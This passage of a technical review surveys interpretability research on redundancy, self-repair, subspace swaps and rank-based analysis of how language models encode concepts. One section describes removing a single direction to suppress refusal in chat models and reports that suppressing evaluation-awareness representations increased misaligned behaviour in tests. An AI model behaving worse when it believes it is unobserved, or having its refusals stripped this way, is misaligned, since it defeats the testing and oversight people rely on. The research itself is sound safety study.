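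The full model got 47 percent of these translations and 55 percent of the formulas right. The researchers switched off some of its weights, leaving a subnetwork that got about 91 percent right on both tasks. Scrubbing all information about phrase boundaries reduced the subnetwork's accuracy to almost zero on both. Scrubbing grammatical dependencies did the same for the formulas but not for the translations. Accuracy fell much less when the researchers scrubbed only the boundaries involved in modifying indirect objects, so they infer that the subnetwork partly relies on a shortcut that doesn't use this structure.

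To check the erasure, Kumon and Yanaka trained a probe on the encoder's last layer. In nearly every condition, there was no test sentence in which the probe labelled every word correctly. Some syntax could still have been readable, because a probe that got 60 percent of words right independently would get a whole ten-word sentence right only 0.6 percent of the time. They had stronger evidence that the edits spared other information, because a probe's accuracy at translating individual content words fell by at most seven percentage points.

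### The Hydra effect

Networks can also compensate when researchers remove whole components instead of directions. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied this in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla language model with 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about which sport Honus Wagner played. They replaced one layer's output with its output for a different prompt and measured the change in the top answer's logit, the score that the model converts into a probability.

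They compared two measures of a layer's importance. Its direct effect is the amount its output adds to the logit, with every other layer held fixed. Its total effect is the change in the logit when the later layers are free to respond. The total effect was smaller for most layers and prompts, although we might expect it to be larger because removing a layer also deprives later layers of its output.

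In one example, removing the attention module at layer 18 made the one at layer 20 contribute more, while other attention modules hardly changed. McGrath and colleagues named this the Hydra effect. They also found that late MLPs normally lower the top answer's logit, and lower it less when an attention module that supports the answer is missing. Compensation was strongest at the middle layers, where the two responses together restored about 70 percent of the lost logit. A layer's direct effect best predicted the size of the compensation at layer 23 of 32, where it accounted for 92 percent of the variance.

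Earlier researchers had suggested that models learn to compensate because of dropout in training, but this model was trained without dropout. McGrath and colleagues suggest that training occasionally breaks components, which would encourage the model to become robust, though they call this conjecture. They also leave open whether later layers restore the missing features or only the logit. The difference matters for redundancy because a later layer can support the right answer without containing a second copy of the deleted layer's concept.

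### How much of the compensation is repair

In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) removed single attention heads from models in several families and tested the models on ordinary text. They define self-repair as the part of a head's lost direct effect that doesn't show up as a drop in the final logit. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3. Many heads in later layers had some self-repair on average, but the amount varied greatly from token to token, and removing a head sometimes improved the prediction.

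Some self-repair comes from layer normalisation, the rescaling step before the output, which divides the residual stream by a number S proportional to its length. Removing a head usually shortens the stream, so the new divisor S′ is smaller and everything left in the stream counts for more:

change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in the head's direct effect.

Suppose the original logit is 15, the head's direct effect falls from 0.5 to 0, and S/S′ is 1.02. The logit then changes by 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21. Rescaling has offset more than half of the expected loss without any other component responding. Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling offset about 30 percent of a head's direct effect on average, but they describe this figure as a rough guide. Replacing a head's output with zeros exaggerates the effect because it shortens the stream most.

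Another part of self-repair comes from neurons that normally cancel some of the head's effect. If a head adds 1 to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7, removing the head also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3. This counts as 0.7 of self-repair, even though the network has no second copy of the head's information. In Llama-7B, the most active of these neurons offset at least 10 percent of a head's direct effect in over 40 percent of cases. Different neurons did this for different prompts.

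Rushing and Nanda also discuss a hypothesis under which real substitutes would be common. Each layer may correct errors that remain in the partial answer held in the residual stream. If one head fails to do a task, the stream would still carry the signal that the task needs doing, and a later head could respond to it. Rushing and Nanda support this with an experiment in which they added some heads' own output to their input, as if the task were already done, and those heads then contributed less. However, heads that do basic jobs, such as copying information from the previous token, don't seem to have substitutes.

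### Backups and counterweights

The best-known candidates for real substitutes are in GPT-2 small. Given a sentence such as "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", three heads help the model answer "Mary". Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) report in *Conditional Co-Ablation* that removing all three reduces the 2.57-logit lead of "Mary" over "John" by only 0.28, because eight backup heads compensate. Removing the backups as well does 1.9 times the damage expected from adding the separate effects.

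Gong and colleagues look for backup heads by measuring how much more the removal of each head matters once the main heads are gone. This method ranked a known backup above another head 94 percent of the time, compared with 67 percent for the best method that examined only the intact model. The figure was about 40 percent when they instead removed other sets of three heads that caused similar damage, so the backups respond to the loss of the main heads in particular. They also removed the main heads while holding the heads their method had selected at their usual outputs. Performance then dropped sharply, which shows that the change in those heads' outputs had been sustaining the behaviour.

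Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, dispute that such components switch on. They asked four language models whether statements were true and found one or two neurons in each that carried over half of the signal for the answer. Then they varied that signal by degrees, from λ = 1 (normal) through 0 (absent) to −1 (reversed), and measured how much later components contributed to the answer. The contribution was close to a straight line:

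E(λ) = own + γλ.

If own is 0.5 and γ is −0.5, the component contributes nothing normally and 0.5 when the signal is absent. It follows the same rule in both cases, although a simple before-and-after test would make it look like a dormant backup that switched on. Of 81 components, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. Ahmad and colleagues call components with negative slopes counterweights. Lines fitted at three signal strengths also predicted the contributions at two new strengths fairly well, with an R² of 0.65 to 0.91 depending on the model. In GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads they could test followed the rule, all as counterweights.

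Ahmad and colleagues attribute at most 4.5 percent of the response to rescaling, compared with Rushing and Nanda's 30 percent. The figures don't necessarily conflict, because reversing a signal may not shorten the stream the way removing a head does. Ahmad and colleagues' main experiments also cover only one task, and they chose components whose outputs favour or suppress words related to truth. A component that responds linearly can still act as a substitute. In the example above, it supplies 0.5 when the original signal is missing.

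In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that even without any deletion, each layer in five of seven model families tends to reverse part of what the previous layer wrote. When they strengthened the earlier layer's contribution, the reversal grew roughly in proportion. When they removed that contribution, the next layer sometimes wrote part of it back, most strongly in early layers.

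Both kinds of compensation can occur in one model. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) removed ten retrieval heads from Pythia-410M one at a time. The backup heads' contribution grew, while heads that normally suppress the copied answer became almost inactive. Cutting only the direct connections from the retrieval heads to the backups didn't make the backups contribute more, so they were probably responding to changes elsewhere in the network.

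### Separating the two kinds of redundancy

A concept can remain available after it is deleted at one layer, either because the same activations hold another usable form of it (redundancy within a layer) or because later layers can supply it after it has gone from those activations (redundancy across depth). To tell these apart, a researcher can erase the concept at one layer and train new probes, both linear and nonlinear, on all the tokens at that layer and at later ones. If a probe succeeds at the edited layer, the concept was redundant within it. If every probe fails there but one succeeds later, this is evidence of redundancy across depth only if the later layers can get the concept by a route that bypasses the edit, such as through tokens the researcher left unedited.

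To test whether the network depends on the returning concept, a researcher can delete it from the stream at one layer, then only from what later layers add to the stream, and then from both. Suppose the separate deletions lower accuracy by 2 and 3 percentage points and the joint deletion lowers it by 40. The two sources can then replace each other, as the main and backup heads do in GPT-2 small. Repeating the first deletion while holding the later layers' additions at their normal values would show whether those additions were already sufficient or had to change in response. Zhang and colleagues showed that spatial extent returns in the galaxy model, but these further deletions would be needed to show whether the model's predictions depend on its return.

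## Changing behaviour through one or a few directions

A network can keep working after a deletion because it has another copy of the concept or because later layers restore it. Researchers can avoid part of this problem by changing the concept's value instead of removing it. If they edit a few directions to make a plural subject singular, and the model then writes "is" instead of "are", those directions are sufficient to control the verb. Such experiments are the strongest evidence that small subspaces carry concepts, but they don't show that the concept is absent from the rest of the layer. An edit can also work by putting the network into a state that never occurs in ordinary use.

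### Distributed alignment search

One way to change a concept's value is to swap part of an activation with the same part from another input. A researcher runs the network on a base input and a source input, then replaces the base activation's contents in some subspace with the source's. If the columns of V are perpendicular directions of length 1 that span the subspace, the edited activation is

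h' = h_base + VVᵀ(h_source − h_base).

For example, suppose the base is (3, 1, 2), the source is (1, 1, 0) and the single direction is w = (0.6, 0.8, 0). The base's value along w is 2.6 and the source's is 1.4, so the swap gives (3, 1, 2) − 1.2 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) = (2.28, 0.04, 2). The result has the source's value of 1.4 along w, and its component perpendicular to w is the same as the base's.

Geiger and colleagues developed distributed alignment search (DAS) to learn which subspace to swap.

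1. Write a simple algorithm for the task, with a named intermediate variable.
2. Swap that variable between two inputs in the algorithm, and record the answer it now gives.
3. Swap a subspace between the same two inputs in the network, and adjust V by gradient descent until the network's answers match the algorithm's. The network's own weights stay fixed.

The score, interchange intervention accuracy, is the share of swaps after which the network gives the algorithm's answer.

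Geiger and colleagues tried DAS on a small network that receives four objects and reports whether (w = x) = (y = z). The algorithm's variables were the two inner equalities, w = x and y = z. In a layer of 16 units, DAS scored 88 percent with one dimension per equality, 97 percent with two, and 100 percent with eight, which filled the layer. A search over groups of whole neurons scored at most 60 percent, with chance at about 50. So a few directions carried nearly all of each equality, which no group of neurons did.

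A perfect score doesn't show what the subspace represents. In a second experiment, a version of BERT classified whether one sentence follows from another that differs by a single word, such as "taxi" and "car". Swapping 64 of the 768 dimensions at layer 9 changed the relation between the two words with 100 percent accuracy. But the researchers then ran DAS again inside the subspaces it had found and split each into two parts, one for each word, with 97 to 98 percent accuracy. The subspace stored the two words, and later layers could compute the relation from them.

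Geiger and colleagues also ran DAS on untrained networks that performed at chance. DAS failed when the layers were small, but its score rose when they were orders of magnitude wider than the 16-number input. The researchers present this as a check that DAS can't build new behaviour out of random structure. The rise in score also means that a very wide layer contains some directions that control the output even though the network never learned to use them.

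### One direction for verbal number

Guerner, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing*, propose four criteria for a subspace that carries a concept.

- **Erasure:** the rest of the activation has no information about the concept.
- **Encapsulation:** the subspace has all the information about the concept.
- **Containment:** the subspace has no other information about the next word.
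- **Stability:** the rest of the activation keeps all the other information about the next word.

They measure information from the language model's own next-word probabilities, so they don't need a probe. Correlations would still distort the results. If a model used "walk" only in the plural and "go" only in the singular, the choice of verb would give away the number even after a perfect deletion. Guerner and colleagues therefore combine the subspace part of one activation with the remainder of an unrelated one, which breaks the correlation. Two of the scores are then

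erasure = 1 − I(C; H_rest) / I(C; H)

encapsulation = I(C; H_sub) / I(C; H),

where C is the concept, H is the whole activation, and the researchers compute the information in each part from the recombined activations. A perfect score is 1. For a concept with two values, they used LEACE to find a single direction.

| Concept | Model | Erasure | Encapsulation | Containment | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
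| English verbal number | GPT-2 large | 0.78 | 0.52 | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| English verbal number | Llama 2 | 0.76 | 0.55 | 0.78 | 1.05 |
| French grammatical gender | French GPT-2 | 0.57 | 0.34 | 0.93 | 0.95 |

The direction for verbal number contained only a little over half of the information about number, but changing the activation along it was enough to control the verb. The researchers replaced each activation's component along this direction with components from singular or plural contexts and left the rest unchanged. They checked whether the model assigned a higher probability to the singular or plural form of the verb, such as "walks" or "walk". In both English models, the more probable form matched the number of the replacement almost as reliably as it had matched the grammar of the original sentence.

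The same intervention failed for French gender, where it did worse than erasing the direction. Guerner and colleagues attribute this to the French model being smaller and having less training data, and they note that smaller English models also did worse. Their explanation is plausible, but they tested only one-dimensional subspaces. The French model may instead encode gender along more than one direction, or along different directions in different contexts.

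The English result is also less surprising because the researchers edited the model's final activation, which the output layer multiplies by a weight vector for each word. As with the parity networks, the choice between two words at that point depends on a single direction, the difference between their weight vectors. The experiment also shows that one direction works for many verbs, but it doesn't show how earlier layers encode number.

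### Correctness in a few dimensions

In *The Confidence Manifold*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied how 11 language models represent whether an answer is correct. Most of their tests used TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. They scored probes by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen incorrect one, so chance is 0.5.

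Cho and colleagues compressed the activations with partial least squares (PLS), a method that selects directions by their covariance with the label. In every model, probes performed best with two to eight dimensions and worse with more. For GPT-2, AUC fell from 0.758 with three dimensions to 0.621 with 32. They argue that extra dimensions would not have hurt performance if correctness were spread across many directions.

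This doesn't rule out copies. For a concept with two values, the first PLS direction is the mean difference, which would combine any number of noisy copies into one direction. Further dimensions can lower the score because they let the probe fit more of the noise in a limited set of examples.

Steering, which means adding a multiple of a direction to the activations while the model generates text, gives evidence about behaviour. Cho and colleagues learned each direction from 200 questions and tested it on the other 617. The table shows the difference in error rate, in percentage points, between the strongest push towards "incorrect" and the strongest push towards "correct". The perpendicular control is a random direction with its component along the learned direction removed.

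| Model | Learned direction | Random direction | Perpendicular direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 7B | 9.1 | −0.8 | −0.3 |
| Qwen2 1.5B | 9.1 | −1.0 | −0.5 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 10.0 | 2.1 | 3.2 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 5.3 | −1.9 | −1.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.4 | 1.6 | 0.3 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 2.8 | −3.1 | −4.5 |

The learned direction clearly matters in the Qwen models. In Gemma, the controls changed the error rate about as much as the learned direction did, but the opposite way. The effects are also modest for such large edits. The strongest edit was about a quarter of the average activation's length and lowered Qwen2 7B's error rate only from 56 to 52 percent. The researchers judged answers roughly, by counting the words they shared with known correct and incorrect answers.

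To find out how many dimensions carry the effect, Cho and colleagues ran DAS on five models with subspaces of up to 32 dimensions. The best rank was between one and five, which they take as a bound on the dimension of the causal subspace. But they ran DAS on stored activations and trained the swaps to change a classifier's prediction, so the result doesn't show which dimensions the language model uses to answer. The differences between ranks were also small, with Llama 3.2 3B scoring 0.943 with one dimension, 0.944 with three and 0.935 with 32.

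The deletion results show the same contrast between erasure methods described earlier. Deleting one RLACE direction reduced AUC to chance in all five models, while 32 rounds of INLP left it between 0.58 and 0.75.

Representing correctness also seems to take more directions across datasets than within one. Probes trained on TruthfulQA had an average AUC of only 0.39 to 0.66 on three other datasets, although new probes trained on each of those datasets worked. The direction learned on a fifth dataset, HaluEval, was almost perpendicular to the TruthfulQA one. Training on several datasets at once raised the average AUC on the same three datasets to between 0.73 and 0.91 for models with at least a billion parameters. A model may therefore use different directions for correctness in different settings, or each probe may rely on a feature that correlates with correctness only in its own dataset.

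### Tasks that a model picks up from its prompt

In-context learning is a language model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt. In *In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning*, Tang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3 8B prompts with 12 examples of a relation, such as countries paired with their capitals, followed by a new query. They also made corrupted prompts, for instance by shuffling the answers so that the examples no longer shared a relation.

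They first copied the query token's whole activation from the clean run into the corrupted run, one layer at a time. This had almost no effect before layer 15 and a large effect after layer 21. At layer 30, they computed the covariance between activations and target answers and kept the directions that accounted for 98 percent of it, which gave a subspace of 68 to 73 dimensions out of 4,096. They then copied different parts of the activation. Accuracy with the clean prompts was 66.0 percent.

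| Part copied from the clean run | Dimensions | Accuracy | Share of the lost accuracy restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 40.0% | 0% |
| The subspace | 73 | 60.5% | 78.8% |
| Everything except the subspace | 4,023 | 40.0% | 0% |
| The whole activation | 4,096 | 65.5% | 98.1% |

The researchers also copied the subspace from a prompt about a different relation, and the model's answer followed the new relation 58.8 percent of the time. The rate was 2.3 percent with random subspaces of the same rank, 3.3 percent with subspaces estimated from unrelated tasks, and 2.5 percent with no edit. These controls are good evidence that the effect depends on the directions and not merely on the size of the edit.

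It is less clear that the subspace represents the task. The average activations for 34 relations differ along at most 33 directions, so a subspace of 73 dimensions probably contains more than the identity of the relation. Layer 30 is also near the end of the model's 32 layers, where the activation may already encode the answer "Paris" as well as the task of naming a capital. Copying the answer would also restore accuracy. A similar ambiguity arose with BERT's representation of "taxi" and "car".

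The 0 percent in the third row is evidence of a low-rank code, but that code could still consist of many copies within the layer. Tang and colleagues chose the subspace to include nearly all the covariance with the targets, so it would also include any linear copies, as the diagonal does in the earlier example h = (c, c).

### A swap that uses a dormant direction

DAS searches for a subspace that changes the output, whether or not the network ordinarily uses it. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) show in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that a swap can succeed even when neither of the directions it relies on carries the concept to the output. They call this an interpretability illusion. It requires a disconnected direction, which varies with the concept but has no effect on later layers, and a dormant direction, which affects later layers but has the same value for all ordinary inputs.

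A two-dimensional example shows how this works. The first coordinate is disconnected and the second is dormant, so the output equals the second coordinate. Input A gives (1, 0) and input B gives (−1, 0), so the output is 0 for both. Copying the first coordinate from A into B gives (1, 0), and the output stays at 0. Copying the second coordinate changes nothing, because it is 0 for both inputs.

Now swap along the diagonal, v = (0.71, 0.71). A has the value 0.71 along it and B has −0.71, so the edited activation is

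B' = (−1, 0) + 1.41 × (0.71, 0.71) = (0, 1).

The output becomes 1 because the edit writes part of a difference in the disconnected coordinate into the dormant one. A researcher who saw only the output would conclude that the diagonal carries the concept.

Makelov and colleagues also built a network whose usual route from input to output is easy to see. For an input x, the hidden activation is (x, 0, x) and the output is 2h₂ + h₃, so the third neuron carries x to the output. For the input 1, the hidden activation is (1, 0, 1). Replacing its component along the direction (1, 1, 0) with the one from a run with the input 5 gives (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. Replacing only the third neuron's value with the one from that run also gives an output of 5.

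The hidden units of an MLP are especially prone to this. Each MLP in GPT-2 small turns 3,072 hidden values into 768 outputs, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the hidden activation don't affect anything later. If the concept correlates with any of them, DAS can combine that dimension with a dormant one.

The researchers found an apparent case of the illusion in the task described earlier, where GPT-2 small has to give "Mary" as the person who receives the drink. Using DAS, they found a direction in the layer 8 MLP that seemed to encode which name came first, although earlier work on this task had found no significant contribution from that MLP. They also found a direction for name order in the residual stream, between the attention heads that write this information and those that use it, and further tests supported its role. They therefore consider swaps in the residual stream less prone to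 the illusion.

The problem also affects attempts to edit facts. Makelov and colleagues show that a swap along one direction is roughly equivalent to a rank-1 edit, a small change in the MLP's weights. Such an edit can therefore change a model's answer about the Eiffel Tower even when it is made in a layer that doesn't store the fact. This may explain why other researchers could edit facts in layers that didn't seem to store them.

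### The dispute over the illusion

To detect the illusion, Makelov and colleagues split a direction into a part that the MLP's output weights map to zero and a part that affects the MLP's output. They then swap along the second part alone. If the effect mostly disappears, the original swap depended on the first part.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that this test can reject a direction that the network really uses. They apply it to the third neuron of the small network above, whose direction splits into

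(0, 0, 1) = (0, −0.4, 0.8) + (0, 0.4, 0.2).

The vector (0, −0.4, 0.8) has no effect on the output, because 2 × (−0.4) + 0.8 = 0. Swapping along (0, 0.4, 0.2) changes the output from 1 to 1.8 instead of from 1 to 5, so it produces 20 percent of the original effect. By this test, the neuron that carries the signal looks illusory.

The calculation depends on the length of (0, 0.4, 0.2), which is 0.45, but Makelov and colleagues define swaps along directions of length 1. Rescaling the vector to length 1 brings the output to the full 5, although Wu and colleagues expect rescaling to make the shortfall worse. The misleading diagonal then also passes the test, because only one direction affects the output in a network with a single output. The small network therefore can't show whether the test works in an MLP with hundreds of outputs.

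Wu and colleagues also argue more generally that there is no reason to expect the directions along which ordinary inputs make activations vary to be perpendicular to everything that later layers ignore. Even a faithful direction will usually have a component that those layers ignore. They therefore regard Makelov and colleagues' cases as facts about the network's geometry that an interpretability method ought to find.

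We can also describe the two-dimensional example using the activations along the two diagonals, (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71). On ordinary inputs, these activations are equal and vary with the concept, but their opposite effects on the output cancel. Swapping only one breaks the cancellation. Makelov and colleagues doubt that networks contain such pairs, because nearly every MLP between two communicating components would need one. Even if the pairs exist, they contribute nothing to ordinary outputs, so they aren't part of the network's own code in the sense used here.

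Wu and colleagues also question whether the GPT-2 example was convincing. Swaps in the MLP layers produced the intended name at most 4.2 percent of the time, although GPT-2 gets 91.6 percent of the original sentences right. Makelov and colleagues had measured how much the swap reduced the gap between the two names' scores, but the gap can shrink a lot without changing the answer. Requiring most answers to change would have ruled out this direction, but it wouldn't rule out the misleading swap in the small network, which works every time.

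### Refusal and evaluation awareness

Refusal is the best-known behaviour that researchers have controlled with one direction. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, found that removing a direction made chat models refuse far less often and that adding it made them refuse harmless requests. Wollschläger and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, found several such directions and also multi-dimensional cones of them. A cone defined by directions v₁, …, v_k contains every combination a₁v₁ + … + a_kv_k with no negative coefficients, so any such mixture also controls refusal.

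A one-dimensional code can produce a cone of effective directions. Suppose refusal moves the activation along m = (1, 0), while later layers respond to its value along w = (0.5, 0.87). An activation c·m then has the value 0.5c along w. Deleting the direction halfway between them, (0.87, 0.5), leaves (0.25c, −0.43c), whose value along w is −0.25c. Deleting any other direction between m and w also reverses the sign, while deleting m or w itself makes the value zero. Adding any of these directions increases the value along w. All of them therefore control refusal when deleted or added, even though refusal moves the activation only along m and later layers respond only to its value along w.

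Perpendicular directions can still affect each other through later layers, so Wollschläger and colleagues searched for refusal directions that stay independent when one of them is deleted. They found such directions, which is stronger evidence than the cones and suggests that refusal has more than one mechanism.

Developers have used similar edits to study evaluation awareness, a model's internal representation that it is being tested. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025) describes suppressing such representations, which increased misaligned behaviour in some tests. Such an increase suggests that the representations affected behaviour, provided that suppressing random directions doesn't cause a similar increase. If behaviour stays the same, the model may still be using another copy of the representation. Refitting the probe after the edit would show whether it can still tell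 tests from real use.

### How one direction can control a redundant code

A large enough edit to one copy of a concept can outweigh the other copies, as with the amplified edits to BERT's relative-clause directions. Suppose a layer contains ten copies, each equal to −1, and the next layer acts on the sign of their sum. Adding 11 to one copy moves the sum from −10 to +1 and flips the output, but ordinary inputs would never change a single copy by more than 2. Researchers should therefore compare the size of an edit with the natural variation along the edited direction.

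A swap uses only values that occur naturally, but it doesn't need to change every copy either. Changing six of the ten copies from −1 to +1 gives a sum of +2, which is enough to flip the output. Guerner and colleagues' direction may have worked similarly, since it controlled the verb with only about half of the information about grammatical number.

A swap along a single direction can also change all ten copies at once. Swapping along (1, 1, …, 1) replaces the whole code, just as deleting that direction removes every copy. The code in this case has rank one, but it is still redundant in the sense that the network could lose several copies and give the same answer.

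Researchers can learn more by also making the opposite swap, which leaves the subspace alone and replaces the rest of the layer. If the subspace contains six of the ten copies, the opposite swap changes the other four and moves the sum from −10 to −2. The output doesn't flip, so judging by accuracy alone, the rest of the layer would seem to contribute nothing. But the opposite swap moved the sum 40 percent of the way to +10, compared with 60 percent for the first swap. So when an opposite swap restores none of the lost accuracy, as in Tang and colleagues' experiment, the rest of the layer may still contribute.

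When later layers add the copies, the two percentages sum to 100. If each swap alone moves the output score nearly all the way, the total approaches 200, and either part is sufficient on its own. If neither swap moves it much but swapping the whole activation does, the network needs both parts to agree.

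## Measuring a network's own code without a probe

The experiments described so far start with a concept labelled by a researcher, so the directions they find depend partly on the labels and the choice of probe. Another approach starts with something the network computes, such as everything a group of neurons adds to the residual stream. The researcher removes that output, puts it back a few directions at a time, and measures how much of it the network needs to work normally.

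### How rank separates copies from other codes

An MLP neuron adds its activation times a fixed vector to the residual stream. If neuron *i* has the activation aᵢ(x) for an input x and the vector uᵢ, a group of *n* neurons adds

a₁(x)u₁ + … + aₙ(x)uₙ.

If the neurons are copies, they all have the same activation s(x), and the sum is s(x)(u₁ + … + uₙ), which lies along one direction however many copies there are. If the neurons carry *r* independent signals, the sum can vary along *r* directions. Rank therefore measures the number of independent signals, regardless of how many neurons copy each one.

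However, a low rank doesn't prove that the neurons are copies. Many weak neurons can contribute to one signal, as in the earlier majority vote of 101 units, and if they all write along the same direction, the rank is also 1. Distinguishing these cases requires also measuring how closely the best single neuron matches the signal.

| What the group of neurons computes | Directions needed | Does one neuron match a signal? |
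|---|---|---|
| One signal, copied many times | One | Yes |
| One signal, pooled from many weak neurons | One | No |
| Many signals, each with its own neuron | Many | Yes |
| Many signals, each spread over many neurons | Many | No |

### A transformer with readable neurons

In *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers*, Oskin (2026) made both measurements on a specially built language model with 12 layers and 125 million parameters. Each MLP neuron combines two detectors, A and B, whose values lie between 0 and 1. Half the neurons, which Oskin calls intersection units, compute A × B. This product is high only when both detectors are on. The other half compute A × (1 − B), which is high when A is on and B is off. Each neuron can also blend its operation with an ordinary activation function, though no neuron ended up using only the ordinary function after training.

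A detector is easiest to read if its value *v* is close to 0 or 1, so Oskin added a training penalty of v(1 − v). On its own, this penalty turned most of the detectors into constants. An identity explains why:

average of v(1 − v) = μ(1 − μ) − variance,

where μ is the detector's average value. A detector that is on for half the inputs and off for the rest has a penalty of 0.25 − 0.25 = 0, but so does one that is always on. Oskin therefore added a second penalty for detectors whose variance falls below 0.003. In the final model, 78 percent of the MLP detectors were both decisive and responsive to the input, compared with 2 percent under the first penalty alone.

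Setting any one intersection unit's output to zero left the model's prediction loss almost unchanged. Removing all of them, in every layer, raised the loss by 0.65 nats, which nearly doubles the model's perplexity, the effective number of equally likely words it chooses between. This contrast doesn't establish redundancy, because it would also appear if every unit contributed something different. If only 1,000 such units shared the 0.65 nats equally, removing one would raise the loss by just 0.00065 nats.

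### Restoring the output at increasing rank

Oskin used rank to distinguish the possibilities:

1. Record what a layer's intersection units add to the residual stream.
2. Delete that contribution.
3. Add back an approximation that uses only *r* directions, and measure how much of the lost performance returns.
4. Repeat with larger values of *r*.

In the first layer, four directions restored 95 percent of the effect. Each of the four signals had copies in about 180 units, and a single unit's activation had a correlation above 0.9 with it. The number of directions needed rose steadily with depth, reaching about 256 of the stream's 768 in layers 9 and 10 (counting the first as layer 0). In those layers, each signal combined 15 to 40 units, and the best single unit had a correlation of only 0.4 to 0.7 with it. Oskin concludes that the early layers copy a few signals while the late layers use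 a distributed code.

The result for the first layer is convincing, but the late layers are harder to interpret for two reasons. First, the directions with the most variance weren't the ones the model's performance depended on. In every layer, one component accounted for 74 to 90 percent of the variance in the units' activations, and a single unit could reproduce that component. Yet in layer 10, restoring the output at rank 1 recovered only 3.7 percent of the lost performance. Searching for important neurons by how strongly they activate would therefore find the wrong ones.

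If Oskin's procedure adds directions in order of variance, as the rank-1 result suggests, it can also overestimate how many directions the model needs. Suppose a layer's output has 255 high-variance directions that later layers ignore and one low-variance direction that they use. Performance would recover only at rank 256, although that one direction would be enough. Choosing directions by their effect on the loss would give a better estimate.

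A rank of 256 covers everything the intersection units compute in that layer, so it doesn't mean that any one concept needs 256 directions. Decomposing the output by variance can also mix separate concepts. An equal mixture of *n* independent signals with the same variance has a correlation of 1/√n with each of them, which is 0.71 for two signals and 0.41 for six. Correlations of 0.4 to 0.7 could therefore arise even if each unit had a separate function.

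Oskin's clearest example of a distributed signal responds to boundaries between clauses and sentences. It is active on words such as "But", "If" and "When" and on the punctuation of reported speech. It involves 21 units, none of which reproduces it alone, and has a small effect on the model's predictions. The signal matches a recognisable concept, so it is unlikely to be a random mixture, but it could still be a family of narrower units, such as one for "But" and another for "If".

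Simple features of tokens didn't need a combination of units. Oskin compared the best single unit in layer 10 with the best linear combination of all the intersection units there, using AUC, for which chance is 0.5:

| Feature of the token | Best single unit | All units combined |
|---|---|---|
| Newline | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| Digit | 0.97 | 0.94 |
| Punctuation | 0.86 | 0.91 |
| Start of a word | 0.81 | 0.87 |
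| Capitalised word | 0.75 | 0.82 |

The combination scored slightly worse on newlines and digits, probably because it has more weights and so can fit more noise. The table shows that one unit is nearly as informative as the whole group, but not how many other units detect the same feature.

### Training the copies away

Oskin then trained new versions of the model with a penalty on correlations between detectors. The penalty is the average squared correlation (R²) over all pairs of detectors in a layer. R² is 1 for two perfect copies and 0 for two independent detectors.

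| Penalty strength | Average correlation | Later units that read each signal | Signals that make up a unit's input | Decisive, responsive detectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.51 | 20.8 | 2.2 | 78.7% |
| 0.001 | 0.11 | 7.6 | 1.2 | 71.2% |
| 0.03 | 0.05 | 4.1 | 5.1 | 63.4% |
| 0.3 | 0.03 | 2.7 | 9.4 | 51.6% |
| 1 | 0.016 | 1.4 | 14.9 | 62.2% |

Without the penalty, the model computed a few signals and sent each to many later units. With the strongest penalty, almost no units shared a signal, and each unit's input came from about 15 sources. The model's predictions didn't get worse. Accuracy on LAMBADA, which tests predicting the last word of a passage, was 23.2 percent without the penalty and 23.9 percent with it. The copies were therefore unnecessary for ordinary text, although Oskin notes that shared signals might help a model combine familiar concepts in new ways, which these tests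 don't measure.

The penalty also made concepts easier to edit. In the original model, changing a concept meant editing a group (median size 562) of units that were active together, and stronger edits had larger side effects on unrelated text. In the decorrelated model, Oskin could edit one unit, and the side effects were about a hundred times smaller.

Oskin describes this change in two ways that are hard to reconcile. He writes in one passage that the concept now occupies a single unit, and in another that the penalty spread each concept more widely. Both may be partly right, since each unit in the decorrelated model has fewer readers but more sources. Low correlation doesn't rule out a distributed code, since the two random bits in the earlier matching example are uncorrelated. Repeating the rank-restoration test on the decorrelated model would show whether its late layers still need hundreds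 of directions.

Oskin argues that ordinary transformers probably have a similar structure, because copying a useful signal is efficient in any network. But in one of Oskin's comparisons, using the prompt "The cat is much bigger", an ordinary transformer of the same size spread its prediction of "than" over about 1,200 components, while the readable model used about 31 and its decorrelated version about 15. The special design therefore changes how concentrated a computation is, so the readable model's structure may not carry over to ordinary transformers. Oskin also trained each version only once, at a small scale. The restoration procedure needs no special neurons, so researchers could apply it directly to an ordinary model.

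### Features behind a probe and features behind the output

If a probe reads the network's own code, the computations that produce the probe's score should overlap with those that produce the network's output. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) measured this overlap in two small language models in *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*. They replaced each model's MLPs with transcoders, which are trained to approximate an MLP's output as a sum of a few active features. They could then trace which features contributed to the logit of the next token, as researchers usually do, and which contributed to the score of a linear probe.

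They then deleted the features that appeared in only one of the two traces, or in both. The table gives the results for Gemma 2 2B.

| Features deleted | Toxicity probe's score | Next token changed | Truthfulness probe's score | Next token changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 102.5 | 0% | 41.9 | 0% |
| Only in the probe's trace | 41.3 | 0% | 29.8 | 25% |
| Only in the output's trace | 101.8 | 100% | 41.8 | 100% |
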